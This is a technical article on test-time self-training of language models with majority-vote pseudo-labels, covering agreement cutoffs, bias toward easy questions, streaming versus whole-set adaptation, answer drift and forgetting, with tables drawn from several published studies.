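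Choosing a cutoff by test score inflates results even when the cutoffs make no real difference. Gkountouras and colleagues trained CANON on AIME 2024 four times with identical settings and got 42.6%, 44.6%, 46.0% and 46.2%. If those had been four different cutoffs, picking the best on test score would have given 46.2%, 1.4 points above their average. Shubeli and colleagues report a similar effect from using test scores to choose the best of their methods separately for each experiment. This gave an average of 0.914, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of posts, compared with 0.906 for the best single method. They describe the higher figure as optimistic.

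SCRL's sweeps measured accuracy on AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, which also appear in its main results. SCRL used the same thresholds for every model and benchmark, which limits how closely the thresholds could fit any one of them. The gains on AIME 2025 are still likely to be somewhat inflated.

### A procedure

1. Sample at the temperature that training will use, with 32 to 64 solutions per question if possible. Merge equivalent answers, and decide whether empty ones count towards the total.
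2. List the coverage of several cutoffs on the test questions. For multiple choice, rule out any cutoff that random guessing would often pass.
3. Find labelled questions of the same format and similar difficulty that are not in the test set. Measure precision there for each range of agreement, then train with and without the cutoff and compare accuracy.
4. If no such questions exist, choose by training method. For CANON-style imitation, use no cutoff. For fine-tuning, stay at or below 0.5. For GRPO on hard open-ended questions, SCRL's 0.375 with a lead of 0.125 is a reasonable start, provided that rejected questions still supply negative labels. For GRPO on questions that the model often gets right, the evidence doesn't favour either choice.
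5. Fix the cutoff before looking at any test score, and use the same one for every benchmark.
6. Recount coverage on each pass through the questions. If very few questions pass, check whether the program is failing to match equivalent answers before lowering the cutoff.

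## Why selection by agreement favours easy questions, and what can be done

A cutoff affects which questions the model trains on as well as how many of the labels are right. Take an invented test set of 100 questions with 8 sampled solutions each. On 50 easy questions, each solution is correct with probability 0.9. On 50 hard ones the probability is 0.3, and the wrong solutions all give different answers, so only the correct answer can collect several votes. If $p$ is the probability of a correct solution, the chance that at least $k$ of the 8 agree is

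$$P(k)=\sum_{j=k}^{8}\binom{8}{j}p^j(1-p)^{8-j}.$$

| Votes required | Easy questions accepted | Hard questions accepted | Hard share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 31% |
| 4 of 8 | 50.0 | 9.7 | 16% |
| 5 of 8 | 49.7 | 2.9 | 6% |
| 6 of 8 | 48.1 | 0.6 | 1% |
| 8 of 8 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0% |

With a cutoff of 6 votes, an easy question is 85 times as likely to pass as a hard one. Every accepted label in this example is correct, so precision is 100% at every cutoff and does not reveal the bias.

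Drawing more samples makes the bias worse. A vote-share cutoff of 0.375 requires 3 votes out of 8 or 24 out of 64. About 45% of the hard questions pass at 8 samples but only about 12% at 64, because their true agreement is 0.3, below the cutoff, and a larger sample estimates it more accurately. The labels rejected at 64 samples are nearly all correct. Even if the wrong solutions were spread over 14 answers at 5% each, the correct answer would get about 19 of the 64 votes and the strongest wrong answer 6 or 7. A rule based only on the lead over the runner-up would accept most of these questions.

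Fine-tuning on every agreeing solution biases the training set further toward easy questions. With a cutoff of 3 votes, hard questions are 31% of the accepted questions but 18% of the training texts (about 80, compared with about 360 from easy questions). Using one solution per question removes this additional bias.

The model also has the least left to learn from the easy questions. Its single-sample accuracy on the 100 questions is 60%. Suppose training makes it solve every accepted question every time and changes nothing else. Accuracy could then reach 65% with a cutoff of 6 votes and 81% with a cutoff of 3. The easy questions can add at most 5 points in total, while the 22 hard questions that pass the lower cutoff can add almost 16.

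### Consistent answers and easy questions

Agreement measures how consistently the model answers, not how easy the question is. Suppose the model makes the same mistake 90% of the time on 5 of the 50 hard questions. Those 5 pass a 6-vote cutoff as often as the easy questions do, so on average about 4.8 of them enter the training set with wrong labels, and precision falls to 91%. Moradi and Mudur's method DiSCTT calls every question above its cutoff "easy", including any that the model consistently gets wrong.

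Easy questions and confident mistakes need different treatment. Easy questions mostly waste computation, but confident mistakes do damage, as the 3-point loss on such questions in the pooled CANON runs showed. Raising the cutoff doesn't help with either, since both pass it. Lowering it adds harder questions but leaves the confident mistakes in.

### Where the gains come from

In the same CANON runs, the high-agreement questions contributed little. The last column is calculated from Gkountouras and colleagues' figures for each band.

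| Agreement before training | Observations | Average gain (points) | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 413 | +8.0 | 34% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 107 | +17.6 | 19% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 122 | +16.0 | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 116 | +15.6 | 19% |
| Above 0.8 | 735 | +1.0 | 8% |

The top band holds about half of the observations but supplies only a twelfth of the gain.

Sorting questions by a noisy measurement can create gains that aren't real. If the model happens to do badly on a question in one set of 32 samples, it will probably do better in the next set even without training. This is regression to the mean, and it makes the questions that look hardest appear to improve most. To check for it on the 83 AMC questions, Gkountouras and colleagues sorted the questions using one set of samples and measured accuracy before training using a second, independent set.

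| Solved before training (first set) | Questions | Accuracy before (second set) | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 0.0% | 2.5% | +2.5 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 11 | 11.4% | 51.1% | +39.8 |
| 25% to 50% | 7 | 40.6% | 70.1% | +29.5 |
| 50% to 75% | 7 | 50.9% | 85.3% | +34.4 |
| Over 75% | 48 | 97.7% | 98.1% | +0.5 |

The 25 questions in the middle three bands account for 95% of the total gain, and the 48 that the model could already solve account for less than 3%. The model solved the 11 questions in the second band only about one time in nine, but that can be enough to win a vote if the wrong answers are scattered. A cutoff of 0.5 would reject a correct answer with so few votes, which helps explain why such a cutoff lowered CANON's score by 4.4 points on this benchmark.

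TTRL seems at first to show the opposite pattern. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five official difficulty levels. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the gain as a share of the maximum possible gain.

| Level | Before | After | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | +45.4 | 61% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | +43.2 | 64% |
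| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | +40.0 | 63% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | +26.2 | 39% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | +16.8 | 22% |

Here the easiest questions gained the most. They were easy by human standards, but the model failed about three quarters of its attempts at level 1 before training. Much of that was probably due to solutions that never finished. The CANON bands instead sort questions by what the model itself could do. Together, the two experiments suggest that training helps little on questions the model already solves or almost never solves, and most on those in between.

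The drop at levels 4 and 5 occurred even though TTRL has no agreement threshold and each level had its own training run, so easy questions couldn't crowd out hard ones. Zuo and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's lack of relevant knowledge, and note that TTRL has no data filtering that would let it build up from easier questions. Less accurate votes on harder questions would also produce this drop. Selection by agreement therefore adds to a difference between easy and hard questions that exists without it.

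### How the tilt grows over repeated rounds

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, studied a loop in which a model samples solutions to its training questions, keeps the correct ones, trains on them and repeats. They checked answers against the true ones instead of taking a vote, so no wrong labels entered the training data. Even so, the training data generated for MATH, a collection of competition problems, contained fewer of the hardest problems than the original set, and the solutions were shorter and more predictable.

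In tail narrowing, the rare and difficult cases at the tail of the distribution disappear first. For example, a bell curve might lose part of its variance whenever the model samples from itself. If each round kept 80% of the variance, four rounds would leave 41%.

The number of samples per question matters a great deal. If a model solves a question 30% of the time, the chance that it produces no correct solution is 70% with one sample, 49% with two and 6% with eight. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, with only one or two samples per question, three of the four models ended up worse than after fine-tuning on the original human-written solutions alone. More samples per question produced gains, mostly in the first round, but progress stopped after the third round.

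Ding and colleagues then added one human-written solution for every question on which the model had found none. Accuracy improved across sample counts and models. This is good evidence that the missing questions matter, but the human-written solutions also gave the model new information, so rebalancing may not explain all of the improvement.

Newer models have the same problem. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, sampled 10 solutions to each of about 8,300 medical exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the three models they tested, got all 10 wrong on more than 500 questions. When they sorted the questions into four equal groups by the number of correct solutions, the easier groups supplied most of the training data.

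A similar result comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021) showed, in theory and in experiments with a broad family of methods, that a model improves most on groups of examples it already does well on, and can get worse on groups it does poorly on. A rise in average accuracy can therefore hide a loss on the hardest questions, so gains are worth reporting separately for each band of starting accuracy.

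### Different training for easy and hard questions

DiSCTT keeps the questions below its cutoff and trains on them with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning. Moradi and Mudur tested the two methods separately on MATH-500. With fine-tuning alone, accuracy improved steadily on levels 1 to 3 but hardly changed on levels 4 and 5, and eventually declined slightly there. Reinforcement learning alone did better at every level but was slow to improve on levels 4 and 5. Combining the two methods improved accuracy faster and gave a higher final accuracy.

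In the full comparison, DiSCTT beat TTRL for all six models on all six benchmarks. The table shows its average lead, calculated from the published scores, beside the share of questions that went to fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Share fine-tuned | Average lead over TTRL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | +6.0 |
| AMC | 25.0% | +8.4 |
| GPQA | 28.8% | +8.1 |
| MATH-500 | 47.0% | +11.5 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% | +12.6 |
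| MMLU | 67.1% | +9.5 |

DiSCTT's lead tends to be larger where more questions go to fine-tuning, as expected if the split helps. But DiSCTT also leads by 6 points on AIME 2024, where about one question in 30 goes to fine-tuning, so something other than the split must explain that lead.

The likely cause is the reward. Where TTRL gives a flat 1 for reaching the majority answer, DiSCTT gives solution $i$

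$$r_i=\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]\,(1+d_i)\,(0.2+0.8\,g_i),$$

where $d_i$ measures how far the model's word-by-word probabilities along this solution differ from the average for the majority group, and $g_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reasoning steps relate to the question. An unusual route to the majority answer earns more than a typical one, provided that it stays on topic. With $g_i=0.8$, for example, a solution with $d_i=0.1$ earns 0.92 and one with $d_i=0.3$ earns 1.09.

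With this reward, unlike with a plain vote, a unanimous question can still change the weights.

Moradi and Mudur added the reward terms one at a time on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 51.4% before self-training. Rewarding only agreement with the majority answer gave 62.8%, close to TTRL's 60.6%. Adding the bonus for unusual routes raised the score to 73.4%, and adding the relevance term raised it to 75.0%. Most of DiSCTT's lead over TTRL on this benchmark therefore comes from the bonus. The clearer benefit of splitting the questions is that it saves computing time.

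The bonus has a drawback that these results don't show. It applies to whichever answer wins the vote, so when the majority is wrong on a hard question, DiSCTT rewards the model for finding new ways to reach the wrong answer.

### Dropping questions on which every solution agrees

An agreement threshold removes the questions with the lowest agreement. It's also possible to remove those with the highest. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) did this in *On-Policy Self-Training* for questions that the model writes itself. Given only a topic, such as "Abstract Algebra", the model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. Training is similar to CANON's, in that the model learns to imitate a slowly updated copy of itself that sees the reasoning and answer.

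Two filters choose the questions. The first keeps a question only if the model reaches the proposed answer again, both when it solves the question from scratch and when it solves a reworded version. This removes badly posed questions. The second, the consensus gate, has the current model solve each question several times and drops the question if every attempt reaches the proposed answer. Since the gate uses the current model, the remaining questions should get harder as the model improves.

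Sick and colleagues measured each filter's effect on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, using Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model. Accuracy was 37.5% before training, 42.7% after training on unfiltered questions, 45.4% with the first filter and 47.7% with both. The second filter, the gate, added 2.3 points, but this result comes from one model on one benchmark.

Questions with full agreement tend to have the most accurate labels, so dropping them raises the share of wrong labels among the rest. Whether this matters depends on the training method. When Sick and colleagues switched off both filters and replaced three quarters of the proposed answers with wrong ones, their method lost 1.9 points but still beat the original model. Fine-tuning on the same data lost 5.7 points and ended 4.4 points below the original model.

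Unlike a generated question, a test question can't be replaced if it is dropped. With fine-tuning on agreeing solutions or GRPO with a plain vote, unanimous questions barely change the weights, so dropping them mainly saves computation. In the CANON study, 44 of the 83 AMC questions were unanimous. Skipping them would remove more than half of the questions from the update step, though the model would still have to sample solutions to identify them. For imitation methods, dropping unanimous questions might also improve accuracy on the rest, but the evidence for that comes from generated questions.

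### Finding more solutions to hard questions

The most direct remedy for a shortage of hard questions is to get more correct solutions to them. Ding and colleagues do this by sampling again, with a hint, on the questions that the model failed. They tried four kinds of hint:

- the true answer
- a complete worked solution
- a stronger model's comments on the failed attempt
- the opening steps of a worked solution, revealed gradually after further failures

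Sampling with hints takes less compute than sampling without them until an attempt succeeds, because it needs fewer attempts. Every hint depends on a known answer or worked solution.

Zhong and colleagues start from the failed solutions themselves. A model sometimes reaches the right answer partway through its reasoning and then talks itself out of it. Their program looks for the step that states the true answer, cuts the text there and has the model give its final answer immediately. They compared this with the true-answer hint, using one round of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

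| Source of training solutions | Medical questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| All correct solutions from ordinary sampling | 41.6% | 69.8% |
| With the true answer as a hint | 41.6% | 69.3% |
| With failed solutions cut at the true answer | 44.5% | 70.7% |

The hint added nothing here, but cutting failed solutions added 2.8 points on the medical questions and 1.0 on GSM8K. Cutting can't help when no step reaches the right answer, which is presumably the case for many of the hardest questions.

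Neither method carries over directly to unlabelled test questions. Using the majority answer in place of the true one would be circular, because the majority is least reliable on the questions that most need a hint. Cutting off losing solutions where they mention the majority answer would turn some of them into votes for it, whether or not it is right.

A program can still partly balance the training set without labels. It can use one solution per question, so that easy questions don't add extra training text. It can spend its extra samples on questions with low agreement, where a larger vote is most likely to change the label. It can also accept a set number of questions from each band of agreement, for example 20 from each fifth of the range, instead of every question above a threshold. The lowest band would include many wrong labels, so this suits methods that tolerate them. None of the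 studies here tested such a quota.

### The case for starting with easy questions

Some researchers see the preference for easy questions as an advantage. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* that a model should learn as people do, mastering simple cases before harder ones. Their method, EasyRL, uses 20,000 maths problems rated for difficulty from 1 to 10. The 2,000 labelled problems are rated between 3 and 4.5, and the 18,000 unlabelled ones between 5 and 10.

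Training starts with GRPO on the labelled problems. The model then solves each unlabelled problem twice and accepts the answer if the two attempts match. When they differ, the model reviews its attempts and may settle on an answer if the entropy of the answers is at most 0.3, the default limit. Two different answers have an entropy of 0.69, so this step must use more than two attempts or a looser limit. A better model retries the problems that remain uncertain in the next round.

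Requiring two matching attempts strongly favours easy questions. In the example at the start of this section, it would accept 81% of the easy questions and 9% of the hard ones. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, none of which supplied training problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 38.5% | 21.4% |
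| GRPO on the 2,000 labelled problems | 35.7% | 43.3% | 23.6% |
| EasyRL, round 1 | 37.1% | 45.3% | 24.4% |
| EasyRL, round 2 | 38.6% | 46.6% | 23.9% |
| EasyRL, round 3 | 40.3% | 50.6% | 24.9% |
| GRPO with labels for all 20,000 | 39.5% | 49.5% | not given |

EasyRL slightly beat training on the full labelled set for both Qwen models. The 7B model improved less in the third round than its 4-point rise suggests, because 3.7 of those points come from two small benchmarks, where it solved six more questions in total.

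Yu and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn and measured average accuracy on the five maths benchmarks and GPQA. Accuracy fell most, by 5.3 points for the 1.5B model and 3.9 for the 7B model, when they removed the selection step and trained on all the unlabelled problems straight after the warm-up. It fell by 2.0 and 3.5 points when they removed the labelled warm-up, and by 2.2 and 1.6 when they stopped after one round.

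They take the rising difficulty of the accepted problems as a sign that the model moves on to harder material. The average difficulty rating was 6.93 for all the unlabelled problems, while the problems accepted in round 3 averaged 7.03 with the smaller model and 7.43 with the larger. Some of that rise is automatic, since each round chooses only from the problems that earlier rounds did not accept.

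This result is compatible with the evidence against strict selection because the settings differ. EasyRL has 18,000 unlabelled problems and scores the model on other questions, so leaving a problem out does little harm if the remaining ones teach skills that transfer. A model that adapts to its own test set has perhaps 30 or 500 questions, and it is also scored on the ones it leaves out. The EasyRL problems were also hard for these models, and a weak majority on hard problems is often wrong.

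EasyRL's practice of postponing uncertain questions instead of discarding them carries over. DiSCTT does something similar, since each of its rounds starts with the consistent questions. EasyRL's labelled warm-up is harder to copy. The small labelled set used to choose an agreement threshold could serve for it, but after training on them the model would do unusually well on those questions, so they would no longer give a fair estimate of precision.

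## The whole test set at once, or questions in a stream

EasyRL can set an uncertain problem aside and return to it later because it has all 18,000 unlabelled problems from the start. A service that answers questions as people send them can't do this, because it has no access to future questions and can't take back an answer it has already sent.

Suppose $N$ test questions arrive in order. Four protocols differ in what the model has trained on when it gives its final answer to question $t$.

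| Protocol | Questions the model has trained on when it answers question $t$ | Model that answers question 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transductive | All $N$ | Fully adapted |
| Stream, update before answer | 1 to $t$ | Trained on question 1 |
| Stream, answer before update | 1 to $t-1$ | Untrained |
| One question at a time, with a reset | $t$ alone | Trained on question 1 |

For question 40 of 100, the model has trained on 100 questions, 40, 39 or 1. Both streaming protocols are online adaptation.

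*A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (Corrales and Ríos Insua, 2026) describes the two streaming protocols for classifiers with a function $\tau(T)$, the last input the model may learn from before it predicts at time $T$. Setting $\tau(T)=T-1$ is standard in online learning, but most methods that adapt classifiers at test time set $\tau(T)=T$. Corrales and Ríos Insua defend this choice, arguing that an input carries information about how the data have shifted and that learning from it leaks no label.

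With majority voting, updating the model on a question before answering it gains less than it seems to. To update on question $t$, the program has to sample perhaps 64 solutions and count the votes, and it could then return the majority answer. If it instead trains on that answer and samples one more solution, the training mostly moves the model towards the same answer. The update helps on later questions, so the fair baseline for question $t$ is the majority vote, not a single sample from the original model. The same baseline applies when the model is trained on one question and then reset.

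On real streams, models usually update in batches. If the weights change after every $B$ answers, the model has trained on $B\lfloor (t-1)/B\rfloor$ questions when it answers question $t$. With $B=100$ and the 500 questions of MATH-500, the model answers the first fifth of the set before its first update. With $B=16$ and the 30 questions of an AIME set, it answers more than half before its first update.

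### Where the distinction comes from

Vladimir Vapnik coined the term "transductive inference". He argued that someone who needs labels for particular known examples should estimate those labels directly, instead of first solving the harder problem of finding a rule for every possible example, as inductive inference does.

Thorsten Joachims applied the idea to documents in *Transductive Inference for Text Classification using Support Vector Machines* (1999). A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. Joachims's version also looked for labels for the test documents that would keep the margin wide around them too. On some tasks it needed only a twentieth as many labelled training documents. The user fixed in advance how many test documents to label positive, a constraint that makes sense only for a whole set.

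Yu Sun and colleagues brought training at test time to neural networks in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2020), and Niu and colleagues credit them with introducing test-time learning. Before classifying an image, the network trained to predict how far a program had rotated it, a task that needs no human labels. The standard version, which corresponds to the protocol with a reset, took ten training steps on one image, classified it and restored the original weights. The online version, which corresponds to the stream that updates before answering, took one step per image and kept the changes. The online version did better on streams of similarly corrupted images, because each step also helped with later images.

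The rotation labels were always correct, since the program had done the rotating. Majority answers can be wrong, so a model that keeps its changes from one question to the next also keeps what it learned from wrong answers.

### Two meanings of "online"

TTRL is transductive. It passes over a fixed test set many times and then answers the same questions with the trained model. Zuo and colleagues call it online in the reinforcement-learning sense that it samples from the current model, and they list streaming data as future work. The method of Haoyu Wang and colleagues is also transductive. They use the term "online adaptation" but make as many as 240 passes over a fixed test set.

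*Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) uses "online" for a strict stream, in which the model receives questions one at a time with no earlier access to the evaluation data, and distinguishes this from TTRL on that basis. Two details usually show which protocol a paper used. If training makes several passes over the scored questions, or if the final model answers all of them, the result is transductive regardless of the title.

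### What the whole set makes possible

Having every question in advance lets a program rank them against each other. Suppose eight questions arrive in pairs, with these agreements:

| Pair | Agreements | Top half of the whole set | Top half of each pair | Cutoff of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.80 | both | 0.90 | both |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.70 | both | 0.75 | both |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.40 | neither | 0.45 | neither |
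| 4 | 0.35, 0.30 | neither | 0.35 | neither |

The "keep the top half" rule selects the first four questions when all eight are available at once. In the stream it selects one question from each pair, and the average agreement of the selected questions falls from 0.79 to 0.61. A fixed cutoff of 0.7 selects the same four either way. This is a practical reason to prefer a fixed cutoff in a stream, although training between pairs would change later agreements and so could change which questions pass.

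A program with the whole set can also repeat the vote after the model has improved. For example, a question's correct answer might start with 30% of the solutions and a wrong one with 35%. If training on other questions reverses the order, a later pass assigns the correct label. In a single-pass stream, each question gets one vote, using the model as it was when the question arrived. Repeated passes make results harder to interpret, though. *MMLA* (2026) points out that higher accuracy across a dataset doesn't establish that feedback from a particular question improved a later attempt at the same question.

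The overall mix of answers is a third source of evidence. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions with four options each. If the options are in random order, about 50 of the correct answers should be A, give or take 6. A model whose majority answer is A on 90 questions is almost certainly wrong on at least 25 of them, even though no single vote looks suspicious. After only 16 questions of a stream, a similar share would be 7 A answers instead of the expected 4, which could easily happen by chance.

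The mix of questions in a batch helps only if the program's assumptions about that mix are right. Mohammad, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, studied image classifiers that label a whole batch jointly. When a batch contained only a few of the possible classes, the classifier's first predictions spread over many more classes than were present. On such batches, TransCLIP, an existing method that relies heavily on the batch's structure, lowered accuracy. It became useful only as the batches covered more classes. Processing questions together therefore doesn't guarantee better evidence if they are few or all of one kind.

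Finally, transductive adaptation improves the early answers as well as the late ones. Suppose a model's accuracy rises in a straight line from 50% to 70% as it works through the questions. It scores 60% on the answers it gave along the way, but 70% if the final model answers every question again. The training is the same in both cases, so the ten-point difference comes only from when each answer was recorded. A transductive score is therefore a poor forecast of the accuracy that the first users of a streaming system would see.

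### Language models in both settings

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, tested one method on the whole test set at once and on questions in a stream. The method trains the model to predict the text of the questions, without using votes, and skips questions whose text the model already predicts well. In the streaming version, the weights changed only once every 100 questions. The table gives results for Llama3-8B-Instruct, scored by how closely the wording of its answers matched reference answers (1 is a perfect match).

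| Subject | Untrained | Whole set | Stream | Share of the gain kept in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 | 44% |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 | 154% |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 | 7% |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 | 14% |

I calculated the last column from their scores. Training on the stream beat the untrained model on all four subjects, but its average gain was only about 39% of the gain from training on the whole test set at once. In agriculture, training on the stream worked better, and I have no good explanation for that.

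Some of the shortfall probably comes from less training. The streaming run made 1,514 backward passes (which compute how to change the weights), and the whole-set run made 4,772. Hu and colleagues say that questions became easier as the model learned, so more were skipped. The same should have happened in the whole-set run, so this doesn't explain the threefold difference.

Tent, a method built for image classifiers that pushes a model to be more confident in its predictions, did badly in both settings, and the order in which questions arrived had little to do with its failure. On geography it scored 0.078 with the whole set and 0.080 in the stream, about a third of the untrained model's score.

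For majority voting, the closest thing to a streaming test of TTRL is a baseline in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026). It runs on ALFWorld, a text simulation where a model does household tasks by typing commands. The baseline updated the weights after every 16 tasks, reused earlier material for 15% of its training data, and ran a 20-task check that could halt the updates. With its weights then frozen, the model succeeded in 197 of 268 episodes (73.5%), compared with 392 of 670 (58.5%) for the model it started from, which had been fine-tuned on its own earlier attempts.

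A 15-point gap is too large to attribute to chance with this many episodes. But the run made two passes over its tasks, and the score measures the final frozen model, not the answers given during the stream. The result is evidence that TTRL can learn from small batches in sequence, though it doesn't show how good the first hundred answers would be.

The memory study that defined the strict stream compares ordinary TTRL with its own method, ELM, which stores what it learns from each question and uses it on later ones. On MATH500, ELM scored higher even though TTRL had the whole test set in advance. The paper's explanation is that 500 questions are enough to build a useful memory, and that TTRL starts to degrade on this benchmark. The result may not carry over to short streams. Reasoning Bank, another memory method that works through a stream, scored 3 to 25 points below TTRL in all five comparisons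 that give figures for both.

### Order effects

The example above takes the order of the pairs as given, but a rule that adjusts itself can depend on order far more. Suppose a program accepts a question if its agreement is above the median of all the agreements so far, including the current one. In the order shown, only the first question (0.90) passes, because the median stays above every later agreement. If the same pairs arrive in reverse, hardest first, seven of the eight pass.

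Order also matters because each update changes the weights used to answer later questions. If a student works through a textbook, the questions on one topic arrive together. If the majority answers to the first few are wrong, training on them can spread the error to the rest of the topic before the model sees any other kind of question. EasyRL put the easier problems first, but a streaming system can't choose the order of its questions.

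Direct measurements of order effects come from image classifiers. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, cite several earlier studies in which streams sorted by class led classifiers to predict only a few classes. Language-model studies more often hold the order fixed. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026), which tests agents that learn from feedback on each task, gives every method the same task order and runs each configuration once because of cost. The comparison is fair for that order, but a different order could change the ranking. Running three or more random orders, plus one sorted by topic, would show how much the differences between methods depend on order.

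### Drift in the mix of answers

A classifier that trains on its own predictions can slowly narrow the range of classes it predicts. A class that is slightly over-predicted gets more training examples, which raises its probability further. Amar and Lindenbaum tracked this with the effective number of classes. The usual formula is

$$C_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k\Bigr),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of recent pseudo-labels that go to class $k$. Four equally common classes give 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6.

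Their remedy keeps a queue of recent predictions and rescales them so that each class gets its target share, by default an equal one. In a four-option example with invented numbers, recent predictions give A 60% of the total probability, B 20%, C 15% and D 5%, and the target is 25% each. The first rescaling multiplies A by 0.42, B by 1.25, C by 1.67 and D by 5. For a question with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, D then becomes the most probable answer, at 75%. The program repeats the rescaling several times. Rescaling can change a question's label, which helps if the model was biased towards A but does harm if A really was the most common correct answer.

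Amar and Lindenbaum tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. Each part of the stream drew about 84% of its images from 50 of the 1,000 classes, and these 50 classes changed between parts. "Clean error" is the error on undamaged images, measured after the stream ended. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Speed of adaptation | Error during the stream | Same, with rescaling | Clean error afterwards | Same, with rescaling |
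|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8 | 48.1 | 76.4 | 21.1 |
| Medium | 48.3 | 42.9 | 25.2 | 18.2 |
| Low | 47.5 | 49.1 | 17.4 | 17.3 |

With fast adaptation, two of the three runs without rescaling collapsed. With slow adaptation, rescaling made the error during the stream slightly worse. Forcing equal shares is wrong when most of the images come from a few classes, and it isn't worth the extra error if the classifier was already stable. Slow adaptation without rescaling had slightly lower error during the stream than fast adaptation with it (47.5% against 48.1%) and clearly lower error afterwards (17.4% against 21.1%), so lowering the learning rate is the first thing to try.

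These results are for classifiers, but a language model could drift in the same way towards one letter on multiple-choice questions. A program can monitor this by counting the letters in the last few hundred pseudo-labels. Open-ended questions have no fixed list of answers, so there is no target mix to compare with.

### Forgetting

Adaptation can make a model fail questions it used to solve. Haoyu Wang and colleagues measured this on MATH500 by taking the questions that each model solved by majority vote before adaptation and counting how many it still solved afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept about 90% of them, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct kept nearly all. Both models also solved some questions they had missed before, so a rise in total accuracy can hide the losses.

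Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, uses a cache to limit this. A unanimous question has no losing solution to pair with a winning one, so it drops out of training. The first time a question becomes unanimous, the program stores its solutions. If a later vote picks a different answer, the program discards the new pairs and fine-tunes on the stored solutions instead. For example, if all 32 solutions to the restaurant question give 108 on the fifth pass and the vote goes to 96 on the twelfth, the program fine-tunes the model on the stored solutions that give 108.

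With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH500, PC-Dr.DPO reached 58.4% accuracy after training with the cache and 56.3% without it. TTRL reached 57.4%, so PC-Dr.DPO's advantage here depended on the cache. Without the cache, pseudo-label accuracy also fell gradually during training. These results cover one model on one benchmark, and a two-point difference could be partly noise.

The cache has two limits. It preserves whichever answer first became unanimous, even if it is wrong. If the model had settled on 96 first and later corrected itself, the cache would pull it back to 96. The cache also works only when the same question repeats, which happens 40 times on MATH500 but never in a single-pass stream without duplicates. A streaming system has to bring old questions back deliberately, as the ALFWorld baseline did with its 15% replay.

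Forgetting can also affect more than the test questions. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes writing twenty facts into a model one after another, then testing it on 100 unrelated questions: 40 from GSM8K, 40 from MMLU and 20 on following format instructions. The updates appeared to damage the model's general ability. The facts were correct, so wrong labels can't be the cause. Updates based on majority votes would add the risk of wrong labels. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on fresh samples adapted best to changing knowledge but was sensitive to noisy rewards, and majority votes provide noisy rewards.

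Training fewer weights helps a model keep its original ability. Hu and colleagues adapted a model to their four subjects either by updating every weight or with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. When tested on GSM8K afterwards, the LoRA version had kept more of that ability.

Comparing accuracy only before and after the stream can miss forgetting that happens midway. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026) defines forgetting as the largest drop in accuracy on a subject over the stream, averaged over every subject except the last, which no later update can overwrite. If accuracy on algebra goes from 60% to 72%, 65% and then 58%, the largest drop is 14 points, but the first and last figures differ by only 2.

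### Resets

Restoring the original weights prevents errors from building up, but the model also loses whatever it has learned. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SLM-TTA* with a model that takes speech and text as input. For each batch of five recordings, they trained the model for up to five steps, generated its answers and then restored the weights. They adapted only 2.58 million of the model's 5.6 billion weights.

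One version trained on pseudo-labels, taking the most probable token at each position as correct. This is like a majority vote, but with only one solution. On speech with background noise, it lowered the word error rate from 5.83% to 5.56%. Another version trained the model to be more confident, ignoring the tokens it was unsure of, and lowered the rate to 4.99%. When the recordings also had echo, pseudo-labels lowered the error rate from 32.7% to 28.7%, and confidence training lowered it to 26.3%. On questions about audio clips, pseudo-labels raised accuracy only from 36.11% to 36.19%.

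The pattern makes sense if resets suit problems that a few steps can fix. Five recordings can be enough for a model to adjust to an echo, but it is unlikely to learn from them how to answer a new kind of question, and the reset erases the little it does learn.

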